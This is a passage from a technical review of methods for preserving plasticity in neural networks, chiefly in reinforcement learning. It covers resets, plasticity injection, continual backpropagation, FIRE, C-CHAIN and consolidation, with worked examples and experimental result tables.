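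Because injection initially leaves the network's output unchanged, it can also test whether an agent has lost plasticity. An experimenter can copy an agent that has stopped improving, inject plasticity into the copy and compare the two. In *Phoenix*, injection doubled the final score, which suggests that the agent had lost plasticity. In *Assault*, it made no difference. The agent had reached a stage where it needed an action that had not mattered before, so its problem was exploration. Injection helped more at higher learning rates and update-to-data ratios, and less in larger networks.

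Plasticity injection keeps performance steady but does not protect against unstable training. If the old head's estimates have diverged to a million, the injected network's estimates also start at a million, and the new weights have to learn to cancel the error. Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the output is undesirable in such cases.

The number of trainable parameters stays the same, but the two frozen heads take extra memory and computing time. Injection can still take less computing time than using a large network from the start. An agent that began small and received an injection at 50 million frames performed as well as an agent with a larger network and took about 20 fewer hours on one GPU.

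### Continual backpropagation

Instead of replacing a whole head at once, continual backpropagation replaces single units throughout training. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, measure a unit's utility with a running average:

utility ← 0.99 × utility + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of absolute outgoing weights)

If a unit's output is steady at 0.5 and its outgoing weights are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, its utility settles at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A unit with the same outgoing weights and an output of 0.01 settles at 0.006, so the algorithm would replace it first. After each ordinary update, the algorithm does the following in every layer:

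1. It updates each unit's age and utility.
2. It adds the number of mature units, multiplied by a small replacement rate, to a running count.
3. When the count exceeds 1, it picks the mature unit with the lowest utility.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights to zero and subtracts 1 from the count.

At a replacement rate of 0.00001, the algorithm replaces about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units. A new unit's outgoing weights are zero, which keeps it from disturbing the output but also gives it a utility of zero. The algorithm therefore protects each new unit from replacement for a fixed number of updates, 1,000 in one experiment.

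Removing the old unit can still change the output slightly. In an earlier version, Dohare and colleagues compensated by adding the unit's average contribution to the next layer's biases. If the unit's average output is 2 and its outgoing weight is 0.1, the receiving unit's bias rises by 0.2. That version also divided a unit's utility by the size of its incoming weights, because a unit with large incoming weights takes longer to change what it computes.

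Continual backpropagation was the most accurate of the methods tested on 5,000 ImageNet tasks. In a CIFAR-100 experiment, networks trained on a growing set of classes, with five new classes added at a time. By the end, an ordinary network was 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch, but continual backpropagation eliminated this shortfall.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot with PPO and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. Standard PPO performed well until the first change and then kept getting worse. PPO with continual backpropagation and a slight L2 penalty on the weights largely kept its ability to adapt. Even with constant friction, standard PPO improved for only about 3 million steps before collapsing, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. An L2 penalty alone reduced the decline but made the weights so small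 that the agent could not commit to good behaviour.

Replacing units mostly keeps performance steady, because each replaced unit contributes little. The reinforcement learning results all include a slight penalty on weight size, because performance without it was highly sensitive to the settings. The penalty also helps training stability by restraining weight growth. The method needs little extra memory, since it stores only one utility value and one age per unit.

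Retention is less certain because the utility average covers only about the last hundred updates, so a unit that an earlier task needed can seem useless soon after the task changes. Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026) similarly object in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* that ReDo, which resets dormant units, discards learned features that may become useful again.

### Ensembles reset one member at a time

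Kim and colleagues train several complete agents, usually two, on one shared buffer and reset them in turn. If each of two agents is reset every 400,000 updates, at one update per step, then a reset occurs every 200,000 steps, when the other agent has trained for 200,000 steps since its own last reset.

At each step, every agent proposes an action, and the critic that has gone longest without a reset rates the proposals. The ensemble then picks an action at random, favouring higher ratings:

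probability of an action ∝ exp(β × its rating / highest rating)

The printed formula reverses the scaling, but this version fits the paper's experiments, where a larger β made the ensemble favour the better action more strongly.

Suppose the ratings are 80 for the trained agent's action and 78 for the newly reset agent's. The ensemble still takes the reset agent's action 22% of the time at β = 50, but less than 0.1% of the time at β = 300. Ratings this close are plausible even when one action is poor, because each rating estimates the total reward if the agent behaves well afterwards, and one mistake may reduce that total only slightly over a long episode. On humanoid running, setting β to 300 nearly eliminated the drops in performance. As the reset agent improves, its ratings rise and the ensemble chooses its actions more often.

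The results vary between tasks. In FourRooms, a small maze where the agent and the goal start in random places, the ensemble learned to reach the goal while DQN failed with and without plain resets. On two Atari games at four updates per step, the average scores were:

| Game | DQN | Plain resets | Reset ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Crazy Climber* | 16,028 | 25,072 | 56,324 |
| *Demon Attack* | 1,088 | 356 | 285 |

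In Safety Gym, the cost critic also influenced the choice of action. The ensemble then earned higher returns than the agent with plain resets, with a much lower safety cost during training. It therefore keeps performance steady, but only as well as its oldest critic can recognise bad actions. Using two agents roughly doubles the memory needed for networks and the computation needed for updates.

### AltNet

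*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and Castro da Silva, 2026) removes the dependence on those ratings by resetting networks at fixed intervals. The method uses two networks, each a complete agent. The active one acts in the environment, and both learn from the resulting data in a shared buffer. At each reset, the passive network takes over, and the active one is wiped and becomes passive. A newly reset network therefore cannot act until the next switch.

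Each network goes 200,000 updates between resets and is passive for the first 100,000, before it starts to act. The networks swap every 100,000 environment steps at one update per step, and every 25,000 steps at four updates per step.

The schedule guarantees that each network gets a certain amount of training, but not that it becomes competent. A passive network cannot try the actions it prefers, so it is prone to the overestimation of untried actions that Voelcker and colleagues described. In AltNet's experiments, however, switching networks did not produce the sharp drops in performance seen with the other reset methods.

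The team compared the methods on four DeepMind Control tasks with ten seeds and a million steps. The figures are returns averaged over all of training and all four tasks, so they reward both fast learning and steady performance:

| Updates per step | AltNet | Reset ensemble | Plain resets | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 543 | 510 | 467 | 430 |
| 4 | 617 | 585 | 565 | 409 |

AltNet's 95% confidence interval was entirely above SAC's in six of the eight combinations of task and update ratio, above that of plain resets in five, and above the ensemble's in two, so its advantage over the ensemble is uncertain. The paper also gives two different averages for the ensemble on one walking task, 643 and 457. A higher β might have narrowed the gap, since the ensemble used 50 and Kim and colleagues needed 300 to nearly eliminate the drops on humanoid running.

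AltNet updates two networks, which roughly doubles the computation, but the extra updates do not explain its advantage over SAC. On a hopping task, AltNet averaged a return of 386 after 500,000 steps with four updates per step for each network. SAC reached 294 with the same total of eight updates per step. Shrinking AltNet's networks until their combined size matched a single SAC network hardly changed its performance, and using four networks instead of two did not help.

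Performance on a running task fell when Maheshwari and colleagues cut the replay buffer from a million transitions to 400,000. It also fell when they stopped the resets after 400,000 steps, so a few early resets were not enough.

AltNet was also tested with PPO, which has no replay buffer, on a simulated ant for 10 million steps. The passive network learned from the active one's latest data. AltNet achieved nearly twice PPO's return and maintained it, while plain resets made performance collapse repeatedly. This result comes from a single environment, but it suggests that a second learner can partly replace the buffer. AltNet helps keep performance steady, but it has no mechanism for limiting value estimates between resets, and the experiments did not test whether it remembers earlier tasks.

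### FIRE

The methods described so far replace weights with random ones. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the existing weights as little as possible while giving each weight matrix a property that makes new learning easier. It makes this change between periods of ordinary training, for example when new data arrive.

They use "stability" to mean retention, and measure it by how close the new weights W̃ are to the old weights W:

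SFE = ‖W − W̃‖²

The squared Frobenius error (SFE) is the sum of the squared changes to the weights. Han and colleagues prove that a small SFE limits how much the relationships between the network's features can change, though the limit becomes loose when the weights are large.

For plasticity, they use the deviation from isometry (DfI):

DfI = ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix. If each column of W holds one unit's incoming weights, DfI is zero when every column has length 1 and all the columns are at right angles. The singular values, which give how strongly the layer stretches inputs in different directions, are then all 1.

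The proofs connect a low DfI to three signs of plasticity: a less sharply curved loss, a higher feature rank and fewer dormant units. They assume idealised inputs, and the result for dormant units leaves out biases, so a unit with a large negative bias could stay dormant even with a DfI of zero.

FIRE combines the two measures in a constrained problem:

minimise ‖W − W̃‖² subject to W̃ᵀW̃ = I

In other words, it looks for the closest matrix to W whose DfI is zero. The solution is

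W̃ = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

This keeps the directions that the layer responds to and sets every singular value to 1.

### A two-by-two example

Take a layer with two inputs and two units. The first unit has incoming weights (0.6, 0.8) and the second has (0, 1). Putting each unit in a column gives

W = [0.6, 0; 0.8, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both columns have length 1, but their dot product is 0.8, so the units respond to similar inputs. Then

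WᵀW = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]

The off-diagonal entries should be zero, so DfI is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. The singular values are 1.34 and 0.45, which means that the layer passes on some input directions three times as strongly as others. Applying the formula gives

(WᵀW)^(−1/2) = [1.491, −0.745; −0.745, 1.491]

Multiplying W by this matrix gives the new weights:

W̃ = [0.894, −0.447; 0.447, 0.894]

The first unit now has weights (0.894, 0.447) and the second has (−0.447, 0.894). Each has turned about 27 degrees away from the other, so they are now at right angles. The SFE is 0.42. Replacing W with the identity matrix would also bring DfI to zero, but the SFE would be 0.80, so it would move the weights further than necessary.

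The weight projection in Normalize-and-Project would leave W unchanged if the layer had started with orthogonal columns of length 1, because W has the same norm as the identity matrix, √2. A method that restores only the norm would therefore not correct the overlap between the two units.

### The approximation and its results

Computing the exact solution is expensive for large matrices, so FIRE approximates it with the Newton–Schulz iteration. It divides W by its norm and then repeats

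X ← 1.5X − 0.5X(XᵀX)

Each iteration changes every singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. In the example, the two values start at 0.949 and 0.316 and reach 1.000 and 0.997 after five iterations.

Five iterations achieve less in a wide layer, because dividing by the norm makes the singular values much smaller. A 512-by-512 matrix whose columns are already orthogonal would start with every singular value at 0.044 and end at about 0.33. Han and colleagues still got strong results with five iterations, which suggests that FIRE can be useful without reaching a DfI of zero. FIRE added less than 1% to training time.

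The main alternative in their tests was shrink-and-perturb, which moves every weight part of the way towards a fresh random value. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticine*, a software package for comparing plasticity methods, give the formula as

new weight = (1 − β) × current weight + β × fresh weight

With β = 0.2, a weight of 2.0 and a fresh value of 0.1 combine to give 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.62. Choosing β is difficult because a small β restores little plasticity and a large one erases useful knowledge.

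In image classification, Han and colleagues trained networks on 10% of the data and then on all of it. FIRE gave the best accuracy on two of three combinations of dataset and architecture. On the third, which used a small image transformer, a method that uses the data to decide how much to shrink the weights did better. When data arrived in ten stages, full resets caused sharp drops in accuracy, while FIRE caused little or none. Continual backpropagation did poorly in these tests, although it had succeeded on CIFAR-100 in Dohare and colleagues' experiments. Han and colleagues suggest that methods aimed at fitting new data do less for generalisation.

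FIRE was also tested on a language model with about 100 million parameters, which was pretrained on Wikipedia text and then trained on a larger mixture of web text. A full reset did worse than ordinary continued training because it threw away useful knowledge. FIRE did better than both, even when pretraining on Wikipedia had run long enough to harm the model that continued training without a reset.

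The reinforcement learning experiments applied each method once, halfway through training at a high update-to-data ratio. FIRE beat shrink-and-perturb on three Atari games. It also beat a full reset on *Asterix* and was competitive with a full reset on the other two games. On three humanoid control tasks, shrink-and-perturb was competitive with FIRE. Plasticity injection did poorly on both the Atari and humanoid tasks, although it had worked well across 57 Atari games at ordinary update-to-data ratios.

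FIRE protects retention by keeping the new weights close to the old ones. It also keeps performance steady, as the small drops after each change show. The evidence on retention is limited because the networks always had access to past data. FIRE does not bound the weights or value estimates once training resumes.

### Dynamical isometry as a continuous penalty

Rosseau and colleagues try to maintain nearly the same property, called dynamical isometry, throughout training. A network has dynamical isometry when the singular values of each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that relates small changes in the layer's input to changes in its output, are all close to 1.

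Rosseau and colleagues start from the neural tangent kernel, whose largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate and whose smallest determines how fast the network learns in its slowest direction. If the largest is 100 times the smallest, a learning rate matched to the largest removes only 1% of the error in that direction per update. Since the next task is unknown, they want the eigenvalues to be similar. Keeping each layer close to isometry approximately achieves this for inputs with no preferred direction.

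The AdamO optimiser uses a penalty that is the same as DfI for layers with at least as many outputs as inputs, and a transposed version for other layers. It makes an ordinary Adam update from the task's gradient, then takes a separate step to reduce the penalty. This keeps the penalty out of Adam's running averages, where it could distort the size of the task updates.

For the two-by-two matrix above, the gradient of the penalty is 4W(WᵀW − I). One step of size 0.01 lowers the dot product between the two units from 0.8 to about 0.74, whereas FIRE brings it to zero at once. The small steps avoid a sudden change in behaviour, but the penalty continues to conflict with the task objective.

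The penalty can also revive dead ReLU units. A dead unit gets no gradient from the task, but the penalty still moves its weights if they overlap with those of other units. As the live units learn, the dead unit's weights shift too, and some input may then activate it. Rosseau and colleagues observed such revivals, though the mechanism does not guarantee them.

PPO agents trained on four miniature Atari-like games for 20 cycles, with 15 million steps per game and eight seeds. The input channels were also shuffled at each change of game. Standard PPO gradually lost its ability to learn, while agents with AdamO performed consistently throughout. AdamO also matched or beat the other methods on random labels, shuffled pixels and shuffled classes. It added a few percent to training time and 4–5% to memory use.

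AdamO helps keep performance steady by avoiding abrupt resets, and helps keep training stable by discouraging weight growth. It does not specifically protect retention. Too strong a penalty could also limit what the network can represent, since the output of a strictly isometric network cannot change faster than its input.

Someone has to choose when to apply FIRE, while AdamO can be used without knowing when the task changes. Han and colleagues found that a similar continuous penalty slowed learning compared with FIRE on two of their image benchmarks. But that penalty was part of the ordinary loss, so the result may not apply to AdamO's separate step.

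## When stability and plasticity do not conflict

The general argument for a conflict has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Stabilisers limit how much a network changes.
2. Learning a new task requires the network to change.
3. Therefore, stabilisers make the network less plastic.

A stabiliser reduces plasticity only if it limits the changes that the new task requires. For example, a method that stops an update on one state from disturbing the estimates for other states limits change but still lets the network fit that state. Even a stabiliser that limits the required changes may preserve more plasticity than it removes if the network would otherwise have diverged and lost plasticity.

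The two-state example shows how divergence can slow later learning. The weight w starts at 10, and its correct value is zero. Each corrective update on state B multiplies w by 0.6, so five of them bring w below 1. If the agent first makes a hundred updates on state A alone, w grows to about 22,000, and getting it below 1 takes 20 corrective updates. Divergence only delays learning here, because the model's single weight stays as easy to change as before. In a deep network, divergence can also damage the features that later learning depends on.

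### Value divergence and the primacy bias

Nikishin and colleagues attributed the primacy bias to overfitting on early experience. Hussing and colleagues think value divergence explains much of it, because their primed critics overestimated values even for transitions in the replay buffer. They trace the divergence mainly to the critic overestimating the value of untried actions.

Their agents varied in how well they recovered from priming. In some runs, the inflated values came down slowly as new data contradicted them, and the agent started learning late. In others, the values dropped suddenly from very high to very low, and the effective rank of the critic's features dropped with them. The rank sometimes recovered, but some agents stayed at a low rank and never learned. These failures suggest that a burst of instability can cause a lasting loss of plasticity, although low rank is only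 an indirect sign of that loss.

If divergence is the main problem, preventing it should make resets less necessary. Hussing and colleagues tested this with output feature normalisation, which divides the critic's last hidden layer, h, by its own length:

Q(s, a) = w · h / ‖h‖

Suppose the output weights w are (10, 10). Without normalisation, features of (3, 4) give a value of 70 and features of (300, 400) give 7,000. With normalisation, both feature vectors become (0.6, 0.8) and give a value of 14. The earlier layers can no longer inflate the estimate by enlarging the features, but the output weights can still grow to raise it if the agent improves and the correct values rise.

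After 100,000 priming updates, an agent with this change began learning immediately, and its value estimates were roughly the right size. On a set of 15 DeepMind Control tasks, it clearly beat SAC without resets at both 8 and 32 updates per step. With 8 updates per step and no resets, its average score was about the same as SAC's with resets and 32 updates per step. On tasks with a simulated dog, SAC with resets did no better than a random policy, while the normalised agent learned well with a single update per step. A reset helps only if the agent has already collected some useful experience, and the SAC agents on the dog tasks had not.

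The normalised agent still did slightly worse at 32 updates per step than at 8, and resetting its actor recovered much of the difference, so divergence was not the only problem. Combining normalisation with resets of both networks gave the highest average scores. On a hopping task, ordinary SAC with resets beat the normalised agent until Hussing and colleagues removed another stabiliser, the rule of using the lower of two critics' estimates. That rule had apparently kept the agent from exploring by making its value estimates too low. Removing it made learning unstable in some other environments, so that component did involve a trade-off between stability and learning.

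### Adding data instead of limiting change

Some stabilisers do not fit the first premise at all. Voelcker and colleagues start from the same problem of untried actions, and they analyse it for a critic built on fixed features. Learning is stable if a certain matrix is positive definite, which roughly means that updates shrink errors in every direction. The matrix splits into two parts:

Σ Dᵢ(I − γPΠ) = Σ Dᵢ(I − γPΠᵢ) + γ Σ DᵢP(Πᵢ − Π)

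Dᵢ describes how often an earlier policy i visited each state and action, P describes how the environment responds, and Πᵢ and Π describe the choices of policy i and the current policy. The first sum on the right treats each policy's data as if the agent were still following that policy, and it causes no instability. The last sum is zero if the current policy matches the old ones, but it can make learning unstable if they differ.

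Holding the current policy close to the old ones would keep that last sum small, but it would also limit what the agent could learn. MAD-TD instead generates the missing experience with a model of the environment, trained to predict rewards and next states. In 5% of each training batch (about 13 transitions in a batch of 256), it replaces the recorded action with the one the current policy would take, and the recorded reward and next state with the model's predictions.

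The model also makes mistakes, but they do not depend on the actor's search for highly rated actions, which tends to find actions the critic overestimates. With this small share of generated data, the agent trained stably at eight updates per step without resets or a large ensemble of critics. On the hardest DeepMind Control tasks, it matched or beat strong earlier methods. SynthER, which fills the buffer with transitions from a generative model, did not solve the problem, so the content of the data matters as well as the amount.

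MAD-TD trains the critic on data that exposes errors in its estimates for untried actions, so those estimates can change sooner. It does this without restricting the critic's weights or holding back its targets. The method should not make the network harder to train on new targets, but only a probe could show whether the network stays easier to train.

### Reducing churn

Other stabilisers do limit change, but mostly in the network's outputs for data outside the current training batch. The change an update causes in these outputs is called churn. In the two-state example, the first update on A also raises B's estimate from 20 to 21.6, so the churn on B is 1.6. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) determines how far this effect spreads. Some churn is useful because it lets a network generalise from one state to similar ones.

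Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* that churn and loss of plasticity reinforce each other. Early in training, a network tends to learn simple functions, in which many inputs share similar gradients, so the rank of its NTK falls. When the next task arrives, an update on one state also changes the estimates for many others. Further updates must then correct these side effects, but they cause more, and the rank falls again.

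Their method, C-CHAIN, draws a reference batch that does not overlap with the training batch. Alongside the ordinary update, it minimises

½ × average of (new output − old output)²

over the reference batch. This pushes the NTK entries that link the two batches towards zero, so an update on one input has less effect on the others. It also shortens or lengthens the ordinary step, depending on how the gradients of the two batches line up. When Tang and colleagues separated these effects in two games, both helped, but weakening the links between inputs helped more.

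They tested C-CHAIN with PPO on ProcGen, a set of 16 games that generate their own levels. An agent played five levels of one game in turn, for 2 million steps each, without being told when the level changed. The table gives the average score during training, added up over all 16 games, with six seeds per game:

| Method | Total score |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 55.0 |
| PPO with a new network for each level | 70.8 |
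| PPO with layer normalisation | 75.2 |
| TRAC, an optimiser for lifelong learning | 77.3 |
| PPO with C-CHAIN | 101.8 |

C-CHAIN had the highest score in 14 of the 16 games. The total is the sum of raw scores, so games with high scores count for more. One of them, *Starpilot*, accounts for a quarter of C-CHAIN's gain over standard PPO.

C-CHAIN also beat agents that started each level with a new network. Tang and colleagues suggest that even a new network loses plasticity within a level, because its policy and data keep changing. The result doesn't prove this, because an agent that keeps its weights can also reuse skills from earlier levels. However, standard PPO also kept its weights and did worse than the agents with new networks, so keeping the weights helped only when combined with C-CHAIN.

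C-CHAIN also raised the average return from 305 to 473 on a sequence of walking tasks, and from 22.0 to 29.5 for Double DQN on a sequence of three miniature Atari-like games. Its advantage was smaller in supervised learning. On MNIST with random labels or shuffled pixels, it beat an unmodified network but not methods that keep the weights small or close to their initial values.

Tang and colleagues think churn matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning because it compounds. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how churn in the value estimates and churn in the policy make each other worse. An accidental change in a value can change the agent's preferred action, which then affects the data and targets for later updates. Supervised learning has no such cycle because the labels do not depend on the network's outputs.

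### NTK rank with opposite results

Tang and colleagues report the NTK for only one game, *Starpilot*, where the NTK's rank stayed high with C-CHAIN but fluctuated and fell with standard PPO. They take a high rank as a sign of preserved plasticity. But in the tests of rational activation functions on reshuffled MNIST labels, the networks that stayed plastic longest had the lowest rank.

These results may be compatible, because rank measures how independent the gradients for different inputs are but not how large they are. Suppose the NTK for two inputs is

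[1, 0; 0, 1]

The network can then change either output without affecting the other. Multiplying every entry of the matrix by 0.0001 leaves its rank at 2 but makes plain gradient descent 10,000 times slower. The constrained functions drifted towards flat shapes, which would shrink the gradients for all inputs without making them more alike. In *Starpilot*, standard PPO had the reverse problem, with gradients that were large but too alike.

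A falling rank would then be a sign of only one of these two ways to lose plasticity. No experiment has tested this explanation, but one could do so by recording both the rank and the overall size of the NTK while a network with constrained functions loses plasticity. Adam would offset some of the slowdown by rescaling small gradients.

### Noisy observations and actions

Bordne and Biedenkapp tracked value estimates and plasticity, using their corrected probe, while agents learned with random noise added to either their observations or their actions. They trained SAC for a million steps on three DeepMind Control tasks, in which a two-legged walker runs, a four-legged body runs and a humanoid walks. For each task and noise level, they compared ordinary SAC, SAC with layer normalisation, SAC with a full reset every 200,000 steps, and SAC with both. They used five seeds and each method's best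 update ratio out of 1, 4 and 8.

Averaged over the three tasks, the advantage of resets over ordinary SAC grew as the observations became noisier. Resets alone also beat resets with layer normalisation at all three noise levels. The gains came from the two harder tasks, since none of the methods helped on the two-legged walker task.

With noisy actions, resets still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the noise, and the ranking of the two reset methods reversed. Bordne and Biedenkapp describe the rankings under action noise as inconsistent, so the reversal is only weak evidence that layer normalisation helps with noisy actions. It does show that the result for noisy observations is not a general rule against combining the two methods.

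The probe results suggest why combining resets with layer normalisation did worse with noisy observations. On the harder tasks at the highest noise level, agents that used only resets eventually lost almost no plasticity between resets. With layer normalisation added, plasticity kept dropping after every reset. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that layer normalisation mainly prevents values from diverging and allows some plasticity loss. This is the kind of trade-off that the general argument predicts. One possible cause of the plasticity loss is that the effective learning rate shrinks as the weights grow between resets.

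Diverging value estimates caused the most severe failure. On the four-legged task with the noisiest observations, the value estimates of ordinary SAC rose sharply and training never recovered. Loss of plasticity without divergence tended to lower performance only gradually. Bordne and Biedenkapp therefore consider keeping values stable more important for SAC in noisy environments than preventing overfitting to early data. Their evidence comes mainly from one task, because values did not diverge in the same way on the humanoid.

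On the four-legged task, most runs that failed to beat a random policy had also suffered a catastrophic loss of plasticity. The correlation does not show which came first, and divergence may have caused both. On the easy two-legged task, noise made the critics more plastic on average, but agents with more plastic critics scored slightly worse. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that noise stopped these agents from settling early on a simple behaviour. High plasticity does not always indicate successful learning.

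### Gradual change

The second premise, that a new task requires change, is weaker if the new task differs only slightly from the old one. Liu and Mou argue that an abrupt task change suddenly alters how the loss depends on the weights, which can trap the network in a poor solution. A gradual change lets the network follow a good solution as it moves. If gradual change does little damage to plasticity, a reset repairs little but still disrupts what the agent has learned.

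Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, tested reinforcement learning agents under this kind of change. They use "stability" to mean retention. In their control tasks, the masses of four simulated bodies followed a noisy wave and changed every ten episodes. The base agent was TD3, an actor-critic algorithm similar to SAC. They compared two methods for restoring plasticity (continual backpropagation and plasticity injection in the last layer) with two methods for protecting existing knowledge.

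One of the protective methods was elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty for changing weights that seem important:

Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its earlier value, Fᵢ estimates its importance from squared gradients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If one weight has an importance of 10 and another has 0.1, moving the first by a given amount costs a hundred times as much.

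The other was synaptic consolidation, which comes from a model of memory in the brain. It keeps several copies of every weight and updates them at different speeds. Only the fastest copy, u₁, learns directly from the loss. After each ordinary update, neighbouring copies move towards each other:

uₖ ← uₖ + (1/Cₖ) × [gₖ₋₁ × (uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ × (uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)]

A larger capacity Cₖ makes copy k harder to move, and gₖ sets the strength of the connection between copies k and k + 1. Capacities rise and connections weaken along the chain, so each copy changes more slowly than the one before it. The fastest copy has no faster neighbour, so its update has only the second term. The slowest copy is pulled weakly towards zero, much like slow weight decay.

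For example, suppose a weight's copies all start at 0 and an unusual batch pushes the fastest one to 1. With a connection of 0.125 and capacities of 1 and 2, one exchange lowers the fastest copy to 0.875 and raises the second to about 0.06. The slower copies keep pulling the weight back if later batches do not reinforce the change. If later batches hold the fastest copy at 1, the second copy gets halfway there in about 11 updates (ignoring the pull from the third), and the resistance fades. Synaptic consolidation therefore mainly opposes brief changes, whereas elastic weight consolidation opposes any departure from the earlier weights until it updates those reference weights.

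A target network is also a slow copy, but it affects the online weights only through the training targets, whereas the slow copies in synaptic consolidation change the online weights directly. The copies have to interact through plain updates, because Adam would rescale the updates and erase the difference in speed between copies. The copies also have to be updated in sequence, so each additional one slows training.

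Both protective methods did better than plasticity injection and continual backpropagation, and synaptic consolidation did best. Continual backpropagation generally did no better than unmodified TD3, and it collapsed completely on the humanoid. Chua and colleagues got the best results in their main experiments by applying synaptic consolidation to successor features, which predict the features of the states an agent will visit. Multiplying these predictions by reward weights gives the value estimate. TD3 and its variants still did worse when given larger networks, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain.

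Chua and colleagues conclude that a lack of stability, as they define it, limited these agents more than a lack of plasticity. Their experiments support only the narrower conclusion that the two plasticity methods did not help. They did not measure plasticity directly, and they acknowledge that injecting new weights into a critic can itself hurt an actor-critic agent. Memory also helps in this task because the wave keeps returning to masses the agent has already experienced. Consolidation also helped when the changes were less regular, but the additional gain from successor features then shrank or disappeared on the more complex bodies.

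The ranking was similar in a navigation task where a slippery floor randomly replaced some of the agent's actions. Consolidation again beat plasticity injection. The chance of slipping changed gradually, but the rewards for two coloured boxes swapped abruptly every 5 million frames. Gradual change therefore cannot fully explain the ranking, and the return of earlier reward rules may have mattered as much.

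### Three regimes of fine-tuning

An agent's existing knowledge is not always worth protecting. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni et al., 2025) studies agents that first learn from a fixed dataset and then from their own experience. It predicts which methods will work by comparing the pretrained policy's return with the dataset's average return. If the policy's return is higher, training should stay close to the policy. If the dataset's is higher, training should keep using the dataset, and may even discard the pretrained weights. If they are about equal, the choice should matter little.

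They define stability and plasticity in terms of returns. Stability is the lowest return during fine-tuning minus the better of the two starting numbers, and plasticity is the highest return minus the lowest. This gives

best return = better starting number + stability + plasticity

Suppose the policy starts at 60, the dataset averages 40, and the agent drops to 50 before climbing to 90. Stability is then −10 and plasticity is 40, which gives a final score of 60 − 10 + 40 = 90. If the agent dropped to 0 before reaching the same 90, its plasticity would be 90. A deeper drop therefore raises the plasticity score even if the network is no better at learning. The definitions themselves create this trade-off, so the equation is not evidence that training stability conflicts with the ability to fit new targets.

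The predictions are still testable, because they concern which methods lead to better results. Li and colleagues combined 21 datasets and tasks with three pretraining algorithms, which gave 63 settings, and ran ten seeds in each. They compared the best method centred on the policy with the best method centred on the dataset:

| Result | Policy better | About equal | Dataset better |
|---|---|---|---|
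| Policy-centred method won | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No significant difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Dataset-centred method won | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The framework was right in 45 of the 63 settings (71%) and predicted the wrong winner in only three. Always predicting a win for the policy-centred method would have been right in 27. When the two starting numbers were about equal, the framework was right in only two of eight settings, although the gaps in those settings were mostly small.

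When the dataset was better, resetting the pretrained weights while continuing to use the data worked better than keeping the weights in 13 of 23 settings. The pretrained network apparently had little useful knowledge and was harder to train than a new one. In a representative case from this group, an agent that stopped using the dataset had an error above 1,000 on the old data during its first 100,000 steps, and its value estimates diverged. Continuing to train on the old data prevented both problems, which protected the agent's knowledge and kept its training stable, and a reset could still restore its plasticity.

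### What the conflict depends on

A stabiliser that limits how far an estimate can move per update can be harmless when the task changes slowly but a serious obstacle after a sudden change. Suppose the limit is 0.02 per update. If the correct value drifts by 0.01 per update, the network can keep up with it. If the correct value jumps by 10, the network needs 500 updates to catch up.

How much a stabiliser hinders learning also depends on what it limits. Tang and colleagues tested weight clipping, which keeps the weights within a fixed range. It did well on simple control problems, but on ProcGen it scored 57.1, barely above standard PPO's 55.0. They suggest that harder games need solutions far from the initial weights, which clipping prevents the network from reaching. C-CHAIN lets the weights move that far and instead limits churn, the side effects of their movement. But on a task where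 a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, C-CHAIN learned slowly at first, possibly because reducing churn also slowed the spread of useful exploratory behaviour to new states.

A constraint that helps for a short time can do harm if it stays in place. Hussing and colleagues reduced divergence during priming by keeping the actor's actions close to those in the buffer, but the same constraint impaired exploration when they kept it throughout training. Li and colleagues studied settings where the pretrained policy was better than the dataset. They compared a continuing penalty on unfamiliar actions with a warm-up that only delayed the first updates by 5,000 steps. The warm-up did better in 27 of 32 settings, and the penalty did better only when the pretrained policy was close to optimal.

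Knowing when to lift a limit is harder. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that most plasticity loss happened early in training, which suggests intervening strongly at first and less often later. But Hussing and colleagues saw values diverge at arbitrary points in a run, so an agent that lifts its limits on a fixed schedule may still become unstable later.
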